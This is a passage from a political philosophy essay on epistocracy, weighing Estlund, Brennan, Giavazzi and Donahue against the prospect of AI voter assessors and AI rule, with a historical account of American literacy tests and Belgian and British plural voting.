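Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what the state should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. Some democrats instead argue against epistocracy on the grounds that politics is a matter of preference, and others on the grounds that everyone has about the same political knowledge. Estlund finds neither argument conclusive.

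Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing better does not by itself give someone a right to rule. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority must rest on something else. If it rested on expertise, and Catholics were right about God and about which laws God wants, they could force everyone else to live under those laws. An atheist could object only by showing that Catholicism was false. In a debate with Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund remarked that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" does not improve the argument.

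Estlund thinks the atheist's objection counts even if the atheist is wrong, but he doesn't think everyone's objection counts. Someone who believes that his own race should rule the others will reject any justification of equal treatment, and we can ignore him. But if only correct objections counted, the Catholics would win again. The qualified acceptability requirement is therefore that a justification must be acceptable to every point of view that isn't crazy, vicious or otherwise disqualified, including some mistaken ones.

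Estlund conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know and those who don't could meet this requirement, since a reasonable person could always suspect the high scorers of some hidden bias. An AI assessor would therefore have to be accurate, and every reasonable citizen would have to be able to see that it was. If they all could, Estlund's objection would be much weaker.

Caplan replied that majorities boss people around too. He thought "because I know best" was a better reason to obey than "because there are more of us". In *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), he suggested that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund granted in *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would, but said that some bosses are legitimate.

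Fairness alone can't make a majority legitimate. A coin toss between two candidates would treat all citizens equally, since none of them could affect the result, but hardly anyone would accept it in place of an election. Estlund concludes that democracy gets part of its authority from a tendency to reach good decisions. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner he privately believes innocent, because a proper trial binds people even when its verdict is wrong. But it binds them only because evidence and cross-examination make trials much more accurate than chance. Similarly, a citizen should pay a somewhat unjust tax if a properly working democracy imposed it. Democracy has to be more accurate than chance and the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, but it needn't be the most accurate procedure overall.

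Caplan's suspicion is partly right, because much depends on which points of view qualify, and Estlund does not settle that. An epistocrat could argue that it would be unreasonable to doubt a competence test after twenty years of good results, while a sceptic could claim to reasonably doubt that elections do better than a coin toss. Estlund's best answer, which Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, is that democracy and epistocracy both involve some people ruling others, but epistocracy adds an invidious comparison between them. Defenders of equal voting have less to justify because it needs no such comparison.

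Landa and Pevnick argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocratic rule that avoids both Estlund's objection and the demographic objection. Citizens with equal votes can give more power to people they consider capable, and no official has to certify anyone as wiser. AI ratings of candidates, if voters were free to ignore them, would fit this argument much better than AI ratings of voters.

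### Taking power from the ignorant

Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's objection by claiming only that incompetent people should not have power over others. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* supports this move by challenging Estlund's account of why people must obey a democracy they never consented to. Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to a government's authority, the refusal has no effect and the authority still binds. The first paper replies that this argument, if it works at all, obliges people to accept whichever procedure best solves their moral problems, which may not be democracy. It adds that qualified points of view could reject giving experts more power but not reducing the power of the ignorant.

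The difference seems smaller than this suggests. If 40 people out of 100 lose their votes, each of the other 60 gains a larger share of power, and the 40 can still ask who decided that they were ignorant. The negative version helps in extreme cases, since few reasonable people would insist that someone who cannot name a single candidate must have a vote. But a rule that excluded only such people would change very few elections.

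In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff argues for a limit on experts' power that doesn't depend on what reasonable people could accept. On this view, an expert has authority over people only if a policy of obeying her doesn't leave them with problems much like the ones they wanted her to solve. If citizens turn to an expert because they can't agree on economic policy, but disagree just as much about who the expert is, they have gained nothing. The same could happen with AI assessors if the parties disagreed about which system to use, each backing the one that ranked its own voters highest.

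### Equal status

Unequal votes may also wrong the people who get fewer of them. Giavazzi (2024), in *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting*, separates two versions of this complaint. The first is that a state disrespects a citizen if it disregards her political judgement because it considers her incompetent, since it then treats her capacity for moral reasoning as worthless. The second is that unequal votes create a social hierarchy. Citizens share institutions they can't easily leave, so if only some have a say over the rules, the rest live under social superiors, even if those superiors govern well.

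Better measurement might make both wrongs worse. Someone who fails a crude written exam can blame the exam, and her neighbours may agree, but she can't do that if she fails an AI assessment that everyone knows is accurate. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that excluding people as incompetent devalues them in public debate, which would not happen if the state excluded people at random. Neighbours who have official proof that someone doesn't understand politics have less reason to listen to her, even about how a law affects her own life.

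The same article argues that an exam differs from a minimum voting age, though Brennan treats the two as similar. Children grow older whatever voters do, but the voters who pass an exam control the schools and can, without malice, keep other people failing by leaving unequal schools as they are. A perfect AI assessor would record those failures accurately but do nothing to prevent them.

An epistocrat can answer that states rank people all the time, and that nobody thinks a driving test insults those who fail. But passing a driving test gives no one authority over the people who failed, whereas voters make laws for everybody. A suffrage exam therefore does real harm by lowering the status of those who fail, and plural voting does less because it leaves everyone some say. The benefit could still outweigh the harm in some cases. If unequal votes would prevent a war, many people would accept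 the loss of status, including some of those who suffered it. The objection is strongest when the expected improvement in policy is small or uncertain, and so far nobody has shown that an exam would improve policy much.

### A duty to prepare

Giavazzi thinks that some conditions on voting are compatible with equality. He bases them on what voters owe each other rather than on a claim that they would improve policy. When housemates clean a house together, each may insist that the others make a reasonable effort, and someone who does a careless job owes the rest an explanation. Voting is also a joint activity, with much higher stakes, so voters owe each other a responsible vote. On this view, a careless voter disregards the people she is deciding with, even though a single vote almost never changes the result.

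Voters answer to one another, so Giavazzi rules out "vertical" scrutiny by experts or officials. He suggests that everyone who wants to vote should take a course when they register, whatever their education. It might include moderated debates, mock elections, and panels of politicians and experts from across the political spectrum. There would be no test at the end, and anyone who took part could vote. Research on political accountability distinguishes penalties for refusing to answer for one's conduct from penalties for answering badly. Giavazzi argues that accountability requires only penalties for refusal, and that penalties for bad answers can do harm because people start working to satisfy the examiner.

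In another of Giavazzi's examples, a household is choosing an energy supplier, and the others tell a member who refuses to come to the meetings that he gets no say unless he comes. This doesn't make him their inferior, because the rule applies to all of them and he is free to join in. A citizen who skips the course is in much the same position, provided she really could have attended. Giavazzi accepts that the cost of attending might keep disadvantaged people away, and mentions paying people to come, as the ancient Greeks paid citizens to attend the assembly.

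The weak point in Giavazzi's proposal is that attending a course may not lead people to vote responsibly. He says voters owe each other more than attendance, and admits that a course without a test may not ensure they do more. A voter could attend every session and pay no attention. The proposal largely answers the egalitarian objections, but only by giving up the selection of competent voters that epistocrats want.

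An AI tutor could make such a course much easier to take, particularly for parents and shift workers, because it could explain and debate the issues at home at any hour. But taking the course alone would remove the contact with other voters that suits a scheme of mutual accountability, and some people would probably send an AI agent to take it for them. If the tutor also judged whether a voter had engaged well enough, it would become the kind of examiner that Giavazzi wanted to avoid.

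### AI rule and collective moral achievement

Under AI rule no citizen would have more power than another, because none would have any. Donahue uses this case to argue that epistocracy has a deeper fault than unfairness between citizens. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to decide correctly. Under AI rule, that is an AI system more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively.
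2. The most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule.
3. AI rule would still give a people too little opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
4. The same is true of every other form of epistocracy.
5. So epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, however well it decides.

How far step 2 holds depends on the objection. AI rule would involve no voters, so nobody would need to identify competent ones. The demographic objection concerns an unrepresentative electorate, so it would not apply directly. A system might pick up similar biases from its training data, but then it would not be the accurate ruler that step 1 describes. Hierarchy among citizens would also disappear, unless the people who owned or maintained the system became rulers in practice. AI rule would disregard everyone's judgement, which may still be disrespectful, but it would not single anybody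 out.

Estlund's objection still seems to apply, because a reasonable citizen can ask what makes the AI boss. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this argument about superintelligent systems and adds an objection from republican political theory. On that theory, people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if they never use it. Citizens who could not effectively contest an AI ruler's decisions would be unfree in this sense, however kindly it treated them. So we can reject AI rule without Donahue's objection, although that objection may still be a good one.

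In step 3, "a people" means a political community rather than its individual members. Individuals under AI rule could still be brave or generous. But suppose an AI ruler abolished slavery. The country would be more just, and its citizens might have obeyed gladly, yet they could not say that they had abolished slavery. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that even if an AI system could identify the public's judgements, democracy also requires citizens to decide together and answer for what they decide.

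Most people would regret losing the chance for collective achievement, but its value probably cannot outweigh large differences in the quality of government. The people harmed by a bad decision are often not the people who would get the credit for a good one. A child may die because voters chose a bad health policy, for example, and Brennan's competence principle is meant to protect people like her. An AI ruler that decided correctly would also take the value of collective achievement into account, and might leave many questions to the citizens for that reason. Donahue's objection may therefore be a better reason to limit what an AI should decide than to reject AI government altogether.

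Step 4 is harder to accept. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, when fewer than one in ten British adults could vote, and people still commonly describe this as something Britain achieved. Many Britons without a vote had signed petitions for abolition, so a people can apparently achieve things through protest and persuasion as well as by voting. A suffrage exam would leave those routes open. Donahue's objection is therefore strong against AI rule but much weaker against an exam. The objections from equal status are much stronger against an exam than against AI rule.

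Donahue says his argument should guide the use of digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. An AI assessor that rated candidates would take little away from a people's achievements, because voters would still choose. An AI voting adviser is harder to judge. A voter who reads its explanation and makes up her own mind loses nothing compared with someone who reads a newspaper. But if nearly everyone copied one system's recommendations, that system would decide elections almost as fully as under AI rule, without any change in the law.

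### Grounds that citizens can examine

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The state must therefore be able to justify its power with reasons that citizens can follow, which philosophers call public reason. Someone who fails a written exam can ask to see her paper and the answer key. If an AI assessor gives a citizen 61 points when voting requires 65, she needs to know why she fell four points short, whether the system treated other people the same way, and whether the things it counted against her should count, but she can't learn any of this from the score.

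Rost distinguishes opaque systems from incomprehensible ones. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it, which engineers may be able to fix. It is incomprehensible if people could not follow its reasoning even with full access, which Rost considers a structural failure of legitimacy. An AI that assesses voters could easily be opaque, but it need not be incomprehensible, since human examiners can also judge how well someone understands politics.

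Even opacity has proved hard to remedy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. As Rost recounts, COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. The court let judges keep using the scores to inform sentences but not to determine them, and it required warnings about the program's limitations. Journalists found substantial racial disparities in its predictions, and later research found that it did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. A suffrage exam run on a private company's model would raise the same problem for an entire electorate.

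Disclosure would help, but a language model can write a fluent explanation of any score, and that explanation may not describe what produced it. A better safeguard would be to publish a marking scheme and require that a human panel, working from the interview transcript, could reach roughly the same mark. The state would then have to give up any advantage that depended on reasoning people can't follow. That seems a small sacrifice for a test of voters, though Rost points out that a superintelligent ruler limited in this way would lose what was supposed to justify its rule.

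Raz's account of authority offers a way around the problem, because people can rely on an authority's record without following its reasoning, as they do with central banks. Rost replies that people must still be able to judge that record for themselves, and that a ruler far more capable than its subjects could influence the measures they use to judge it. An AI that assesses voters raises a more basic difficulty, because there is no agreed record of correct votes to check its scores against.

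### Binding and advisory uses

Proposals for AI in politics usually make the same distinction as the Wisconsin court, between informing a decision and determining it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) applies it to systems that summarise what a public wants. On some existing platforms, participants write statements and rate each other's, and an algorithm picks out the statements that otherwise dissimilar people support. Language models can now also question people about their views and write the summary. By contrast, the computer Multivac in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955) interviews a single citizen each year and then decides who will run the country.

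Revel and Pénigaud object that there is no fixed collective will for a machine to discover. What people want depends partly on how they are asked and on whether they have had to think about other views. Any summary of what they want is therefore an interpretation. Some interpretations are better than others, but the public must be able to question and revise them all. Revel and Pénigaud compare a good summary to a compass, which shows possible directions without prescribing a route, and they oppose using summaries to make binding decisions.

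Advice avoids most of the objections to epistocracy, because giving it doesn't require a right to rule. But it can become binding in practice. An official who overrules a respected system and turns out to be wrong will be blamed, whereas following it provides an excuse, so after a few years officials might almost never overrule it.

### SmartDemocracy

*SmartDemocracy* (Aguilar Blanc, 2025) proposes a constitution that separates advice from decision-making. All adults would belong to a Popular Chamber, which would vote on laws directly and have the final word. A Cognitive Chamber of 150 to 500 members would draft bills and summarise evidence. People could qualify through professional merit, being directly affected by a proposal, or lived experience in an affected community. If too many applied, a weighted lottery would choose among them, and their credentials would expire after 18 months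 to prevent a permanent class of experts from forming. A Synthetic Chamber, an AI system, would forecast the effects of bills and monitor laws in force. It could not veto anything, and the constitution would forbid any AI system to give citizens political scores.

Aguilar Blanc's scheme largely avoids objections based on equal status because nobody's vote would depend on a test. To address opacity, every AI opinion would come with a plain explanation, and its code and data would be public. A committee of 21 citizens chosen by lot would review each opinion before publication. If the committee rejected fewer than 5% of opinions for two consecutive quarters, auditors would check whether its members had become too deferential to the AI.

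Yet the AI's opinions would have legal force. The system would rate each bill's risk, and bills would need a simple majority at low risk, 55% at medium risk and 60% at high risk. The system would also issue an alert when a policy missed its targets by a set margin, and three quarterly alerts in a row would end the policy unless the Popular Chamber renewed it. Because its ratings would set the majority each bill needs, the Synthetic Chamber would have considerable power over which laws pass, although Aguilar Blanc describes it as having no coercive power. The citizen committee could correct a bad rating, which reduces the problem, but it would be simpler to let the Popular Chamber set the threshold after reading the AI's opinion. Nobody has yet tried the complete scheme.

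### What the public says it would accept

Surveys give some idea of whether a system could last, but they can't show whether it meets Estlund's requirement, because he asks what reasonable people could accept, not what people say they like. The Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) reports on a survey that asked 30,861 adults in 24 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. In the median country, 58% called this a good way to govern. The question did not mention taking away anyone's vote, so it measures support for technocracy better than support for epistocracy.

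In the 2021 IE University survey, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Respondents could favour this and still expect humans to hold most of the seats, and some may just have liked the idea of fewer politicians. The sample averages about 250 people per country, so national figures have a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Neither survey asked people whether they would accept a test they might fail.

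## The historical record of literacy tests and plural votes

Between 1855 and 1965, 24 American states made literacy a condition of voting, as Balestri (2021) notes in *The Fight to Read, Write, and Vote*, a Columbia University history thesis. The first tests appeared in the North and usually required a little reading and writing. Southern states adopted them later, mainly to stop Black citizens from voting. Belgium and Britain gave some citizens more than one vote, which was closer to what Mill proposed.

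### Mississippi's understanding clause

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny a citizen the vote because of race. Mississippi had a Black majority, so in 1890 its politicians wrote a state constitution that would keep most Black men from voting without mentioning race. Section 244, reprinted in Macmillan's *Mississippi Constitution (1890)*, required a voter to be able to read any section of the state constitution, or understand it when it was read to him, or "give a reasonable interpretation thereof". The county registrar chose the section and decided whether the answer was reasonable.

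Under this clause, a man who couldn't read could still qualify by explaining what he heard. EBSCO's *Mississippi Constitution Disfranchises Black Voters* describes it as a loophole for illiterate white men. A registrar could read a white farmer a short sentence and accept any explanation, then give a Black schoolteacher a long passage on taxation and reject a good answer. Senator Theodore Bilbo of Mississippi boasted in 1946 that section 244 kept Black people from voting. According to Learning for Justice's *One Person No Vote Voter Suppression and Literacy Tests* (2020), he added that the constitution's chief author had written a document that few white men and no Black people could explain.

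In the late 1860s, Mississippi had more registered Black voters than white ones. In 1892, after the new rules took effect, fewer than 9,000 of the state's roughly 150,000 Black men of voting age were registered. The Mississippi Civil Rights Museum calls the understanding clause the most effective of the new qualifications, but these figures can't show that, because the state also introduced a poll tax, and violence had already driven many Black voters away from the polls. In the 1950s, Mississippi made the test harder by requiring applicants to read, write and interpret, instead of letting them qualify through any one of the old alternatives.

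### Louisiana's registrars

The fullest record of how officials used such a test comes from a federal lawsuit, *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (1963). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana traced the state's rules to a convention of 1898. The delegates considered Mississippi's clause and rejected it as "based on fraud". They chose an education test and a property test instead, and exempted any man who could vote on or before 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana first gained a secure right to vote in 1868, so this "grandfather clause" exempted white families almost exclusively.

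| Voters on the rolls | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| Louisiana, March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |
| 21 parishes, 1956 | 25,361 | 161,069 |
| The same 21 parishes, end of 1960 | 10,256 | 162,427 |

The Supreme Court struck down a similar clause in Oklahoma in 1915, and in 1921 Louisiana adopted the Mississippi test that it had once considered too dishonest. Registrars rarely used it for the next thirty years. The Democratic Party admitted only white voters to its primaries, which decided nearly every election, so few Black citizens had any reason to register. The Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944. By 1956 more than 161,000 Black Louisianans were registered to vote, and segregationist politicians revived the test.

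Supporters of the literacy test described it as a fair measurement. William Shaw, the lawyer for a legislative committee set up to preserve segregation, told registrars that the test measured "native intelligence", not book learning, and that it would work if they administered it correctly and fairly. He also told them that most white people had this intelligence and most Black people did not. The test used cards carrying sections of the state and federal constitutions, and one former registrar testified that the committee's chairman wanted her to give the hard cards to Black applicants. Some registrars also kept cards with model answers, which they showed to white applicants.

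The surviving papers include these answers:

| Subject of the section | Applicant's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of speech | "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" | Accepted |
| Searches and seizures | Nobody can enter a home and take things without a warrant that specifies what to search for and seize | Rejected |
| Peaceful assembly | People may join any group they choose, within the law | Rejected |
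| Tax on railway rolling stock | An owner who lives outside the state pays at most forty mills on the dollar | Rejected |

The first applicant was white and the others were Black. One registrar failed eight Black schoolteachers and passed eight white people who could not read. The federal government chose which examples to put before the court, and the state's four largest parishes never used the test. But in the 21 parishes where the government showed that registrars used it, 8.6% of Black adults were on the rolls at the end of 1962, compared with 66.1% of white adults. The test caused only part of this gap. White activists had also challenged the registrations of thousands of Black voters, who then had to pass the test to get back on the rolls, while most white voters with the same defects in their paperwork stayed on.

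Registrars judged character as well as knowledge. Civil Rights Movement Veterans' *Louisiana Voter Application and Literacy Tests (c. 1963)* notes that a common-law marriage or a child born outside marriage could disqualify an applicant. Applicants also had to swear they were well disposed to the good order of the state, which gave registrars a pretext to refuse anyone who opposed segregation.

### The test on the internet

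The best-known Louisiana literacy test may not be authentic. *The State of Louisiana Literacy Test* (2022), a copy on a New York college's website, gives applicants ten minutes and fails them for a single mistake. Its first instruction is "Draw a line around the number or letter of this sentence," and another is "Cross out the longest word in this line." Fuller versions also include "Spell backwards, forwards." The Jim Crow Museum's *Authentic Literacy Tests?* (2013) quotes the recollection of Jeff Schwartz, who helped Black Louisianans register in 1964, that registrars could fail a Black applicant for either including or omitting the comma.

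*Louisiana literacy test update* (2013) reports that Slate looked for an original but found only later copies and Schwartz's memory of having seen the same test in two parishes that summer. The Civil Rights Movement Veterans site has since removed its copy because it could not corroborate it, and says that the test was unlike those in broad use. The court record is a more reliable source for what Louisiana asked its voters. It shows that registrars didn't need trick questions, because they could ask ordinary ones and decide which answers were right.

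### New York's standardised test

New York tried to remove that discretion. Its voters approved an English literacy requirement in 1921. At first, election inspectors had applicants read aloud from the state constitution and write down some of the words. A commission of educators objected that one inspector might choose ten easy words and another ten hard ones. It also found that half the words in the constitution were above a fourth-grade reading level. The commission designed a reading test for the state's education department, and from 1923 this was the only test New York allowed.

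New York's test was carefully designed for its time. The commission wrote 1,326 short passages, chose 30, and tried them on more than 200 fourth-grade pupils in four cities. It planned to drop any version that fewer than 75% of the pupils passed. Applicants read a passage and answered questions about it in a few words. People could skip the test if they had proof of enough schooling or had been entitled to vote before 1922. New York thus also had a kind of grandfather clause, although it protected existing voters of every race.

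Marking everyone against the same key created a different problem. The instructions rewarded answers copied from the passage and penalised paraphrase. One passage told applicants that policemen enforce the laws and are our friends, and then asked why we should not be afraid of them. The key accepted "They are our friends" and rejected "They don't hurt us", so an applicant could understand the passage and still lose the mark. Balestri argues that the test partly measured whether immigrants would repeat approved views about America.

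In 1924, 23% of the people who took the literacy test in New York City failed it (10,274 of 44,941), all of them foreign-born citizens. Near Columbia University, 13 of 1,364 people failed, while in one almost entirely Italian district, 314 of 592 did. Some people lost their vote without failing the test. At one Brooklyn school that October, officials sent more than 70 applicants home because the exam papers had not arrived.

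Between 1923 and 1929, about 55,000 of the 472,000 people who took New York's literacy test for voters failed (roughly 12%), and an unknown number never tried. The failure rate fell from about 21% in the first year to 10% in 1928 and 6% in 1936. Crawford (1931), in *Operation of the Literacy Test for Voters in New York*, credited better evening schools and stricter English requirements for citizenship, and considered the law a clear success. But Congress had also sharply restricted immigration in 1924, so the figures don't show how much the test encouraged people to learn English.

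The test later excluded many Puerto Ricans, whom nobody had in mind in 1921. They had been American citizens since 1917 and went to school in Spanish, and hundreds of thousands moved to New York after the Second World War. In 1960 fewer than 40% of those in the city could read and write English. Many followed politics in the city's three Spanish-language newspapers, but they had to answer the test in English. José Camacho, a grocer in the Bronx, asked the courts to let him take it in Spanish, and lost in the state courts in 1959 and in federal court in 1961. The federal judge found that Camacho was losing his vote because he was illiterate in English, not because of his race. The judge also called the quality of the Spanish press "immaterial", though it would seem to be the most relevant fact in the case to someone who wants informed voters.

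### From the wording of a test to its effects

For most of this period, American courts asked only whether a test mentioned race or whether someone could prove that officials had abused it. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), a Black man charged with murder challenged his indictment because the grand jurors came from the voting rolls. He argued that the discretion in Mississippi's voting rules was "but a scheme" to reduce Black suffrage (text on Justia). The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the rules did not mention race and he had shown only that officials could misuse them, not that they had done so.

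*Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Oklahoma case, was easier to decide because only race could explain the 1866 cut-off date. Oklahoma responded by giving everyone not yet registered twelve days to register or permanently lose the vote. Most eligible white men were already registered, so the deadline affected almost only Black men. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1939.

A plain literacy test was still lawful in 1959, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld North Carolina's rule that voters must be able to read and write a section of the state constitution (*Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections*). Justice William Douglas wrote that literacy has some relation to the intelligent use of the ballot, though he warned that officials could use a test that was "fair on its face" to discriminate. Brennan's proposals need a similar view, that a state may prefer competent voters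 as long as it tests for competence honestly.

Louisiana's test failed that standard. The district court held in 1963 that it gave registrars unlimited power and had no rational connection with a voter's ability, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965). The courts' decision about its replacement is more relevant to AI. In 1962 Louisiana had introduced an "objective" test in which applicants drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six multiple-choice questions correctly. A clerk could mark it as consistently as a machine, but the district court still barred it in the 21 parishes until they re-registered all their voters or otherwise undid the earlier discrimination. White voters had registered under easier rules, so a harder test for newcomers, even if marked fairly, would have preserved the results of the old one.

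When Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach testified for the Voting Rights Act of 1965, he considered the obvious remedy of making everyone take the new test. He said it would make matters worse, because Southern states had given Black children inferior schools for decades and a uniform test would turn that violation of their rights into an excuse to deny them the vote. Congress instead suspended tests in every state or county that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or voted that year. A county could reinstate its test only by proving that for five years the test had had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying anyone the vote because of race.

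The Act's definition of a test covered any requirement to show an ability to read or interpret "any matter", any educational achievement, knowledge of any particular subject, or good moral character. It would include every suffrage exam Brennan has proposed and an interview with an AI assessor.

Another part of the Act helped New York's Puerto Ricans. It barred states from turning voters away for lack of English if they had completed the sixth grade in an American school that taught in another language, including schools in Puerto Rico. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), as Annenberg Classroom's *English Literacy Tests Cannot Ban Otherwise Qualified Voters* recounts. In a companion case (text on FindLaw), Douglas, who had written the *Lassiter* opinion seven years earlier, went further than his colleagues and argued that the Constitution itself entitled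 a Spanish-speaking citizen to qualify with a Spanish test or a school certificate.

### Gaston County

Gaston County, North Carolina, sought to reinstate its literacy test. In 1962 it had made every voter register again, and its registrars had asked each applicant to copy one of three sentences from the state constitution, almost exactly the exercise that Mill had trusted officials to run honestly. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the county, even though the Court accepted as true the county's claim that it had run the registration fairly and impartially.

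The reason was its schools, which had been segregated for every voter who attended them. Nearly half the county's adults had been of school age between 1908 and 1929, when Black teachers earned between a fifth and a half of what white teachers earned. When North Carolina began certifying teachers in 1919, 98% of the white teachers and 5% of the Black teachers qualified for a regular certificate. Most of the other Black teachers held a permit that the state described as a stopgap until someone competent could be found. Many Black children learned in one-room wooden schoolhouses without desks. By 1960, Black adults over 25 were twice as likely as white adults to have had no schooling at all.

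The county's only witness on this point, a Black headmaster, testified that any of its schools could have taught a child to read well enough to pass the literacy test. The courts gave his testimony little weight, partly because he had arrived in 1932, after the worst years. The Supreme Court concluded that "impartial" administration of the test would only perpetuate the old inequities "in a different form". It said that better schools would help the young but not their parents.

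The ruling is narrow. It interpreted the Voting Rights Act and left *Lassiter* standing, although both cases concerned the same clause of North Carolina's constitution. A county could still win by showing that its segregated schools had made no real difference to who passed. The Court also declined to say how it would rule if the groups differed in literacy for reasons that were not the government's fault. Nobody counted how many people the test had kept from voting, and the Court inferred the harm from the state of the schools, evidence that registrars had rejected some Black applicants, and testimony that others had stayed away. The inference seems reasonable, but an epistocrat could fairly ask how large the effect was when the task was to copy a sentence.

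Still, the case shows that an examiner who treats every applicant alike can deny people the vote because of what the state did to them as children. If Gaston County had used a perfectly consistent AI assessor, it would have had the same defence and lost for the same reason.

In 1970 Congress suspended literacy tests nationwide for five years. All nine justices upheld the suspension that year in *Oregon v. Mitchell*, although they were sharply divided over the law's lowering of the voting age. One argument for the suspension was that a test in Arizona or New York could penalise people for the inferior schooling they had received in the South before moving. Congress made the ban permanent in 1975.

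### Extra votes in Belgium and Britain

Plural voting has a shorter and less brutal record than literacy tests. In Belgium, only about 137,000 men paid enough tax to vote before 1893. After a general strike, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote and gave some men extra votes. A man of 35 with a family got one extra vote if he paid a small household tax, and a man who owned enough land or savings also got one. A diploma from higher education or a certificate of complete secondary schooling brought two. Nobody could have more than three votes in total.

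At the first election under these rules, in 1894, about 850,000 men had one vote, 290,000 had two and 220,000 had three. The men with extra votes made up 38% of the electorate and cast up to 60% of the votes, so the scheme broke Mill's limit on extra votes from the start. It also did little to reward education, since few Belgians had a diploma and most of the extra votes almost certainly went to householders and owners.

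The Catholic Party, which had governed since 1884, won 104 of the 152 seats in 1894 and kept its majority until the First World War. It benefited from plural votes and resisted equal votes for a generation, despite Socialist general strikes for reform in 1902 and 1913. After a war in which men with one vote and men with three had served in the same trenches, the king and the party leaders agreed in November 1918 to drop the extra votes. The 1919 election took place under one man, one vote, before the constitution was amended, and the Catholics lost their majority. The parties had also lowered the voting age to 21, and four years of occupation had changed the country, so we can't say how much of the loss came from ending plural votes.

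British graduates had an extra vote for much longer. Oxford and Cambridge sent their own members to Parliament from 1603, and other universities gained seats in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Graduates could vote both for a university member and in the constituency where they lived. By 1945 the universities had 12 of the 640 seats in the House of Commons. They elected some distinguished independents, such as Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances, and A. P. Herbert, who got Parliament to reform the divorce law. These members are perhaps the best historical evidence in favour of educated voters, though a handful of good members is weak evidence about how a whole electorate of graduates would choose.

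The Labour government abolished the university seats in 1948, along with a second vote for owners of business premises. Labour ministers argued that each person should have one vote. They also stood to gain, since none of the 12 university members elected in 1945 was Labour. At the next election Labour won an overall majority of five, which 12 more opponents would have wiped out. The Conservatives promised to restore the seats but didn't when they returned to power. Both systems ended when politicians who had no use for the extra votes gained enough power to remove them, not after a scandal over how competence was measured.

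### What an automated examiner could change

An AI examiner could have prevented much of what Louisiana's registrars did by drawing questions at random, giving everyone the same help, and applying one standard to every answer. Most of Louisiana's tests were oral and left no record, so a rejected applicant had nothing to show a judge. An AI examiner would leave a transcript, and a court could check the examiner for bias by having it mark thousands of identical answers under different names. It could also have tested José Camacho in Spanish, or a Brooklyn labourer at midnight. It could accept "They don't hurt us" as an answer if the marking scheme allowed paraphrase.

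These gains depend on requiring officials to use the system on everybody. Louisiana's registrars could decide whether to test an applicant at all. Aaron Henry, a civil rights leader in Mississippi, called the tests "a way of registering who they wanted to", according to the National Archives' *Voting Rights in the Early 1960s* (2016). The fairness of the AI interview will not matter much if a clerk can waive it for people he knows, or challenge only certain voters and have them retested.

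No examiner can correct unequal schooling. An AI tutor might help adults catch up, as New York's evening schools did, but a state can offer tutoring without an exam. Someone must also choose the pass mark. New York's officials set theirs at fourth-grade level and intended to raise it over time, and nothing about the test determined where they should stop. If an AI assessor gave a continuous score, changing the pass mark by a few points could add or remove hundreds of thousands of voters, and the people changing it could have a forecast of how each of those voters would vote.

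The most serious difficulty is that incumbents control the exam. Louisiana's governor, lieutenant governor and speaker could dismiss any registrar who passed too many people. With a single AI system, they could have reached every parish through one instruction to the developer instead of supervising dozens of registrars. Publishing the marking scheme and letting outsiders test the system would make such an instruction harder to hide. But Mississippi's test lasted for 75 years even though its politicians hardly hid what they were doing.

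### Whether past abuse settles the question

Brennan replies that the people who ran the tests deserve condemnation, but that their abuses do not show that an honest exam would be unjust. Southern officials gave the tests in bad faith, as a pretext for excluding Black citizens regardless of what they knew, rather than to find competent voters.

This is right as a point of logic, and Louisiana offers some support for it. From 1921 to 1944, the state kept Black citizens to under 1% of its voters while hardly using its test, because the white primary was enough. Politicians who want to exclude a group will use whatever rule is available, including rules about party membership, residence or taxes, and nobody concludes from this that parties or taxes are unjust in principle.

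But the reply deals only with bad faith. Gaston County lost in the Supreme Court even though the Court accepted that it had registered voters fairly. Many New York legislators wanted fewer immigrant voters, but the educators who wrote and marked the state's test seem to have believed in it. Even so, everyone who failed it in New York City in 1924 was foreign-born. Brennan expects his own exam to produce skewed results at first, so he can't treat such results as peculiar to Jim Crow.

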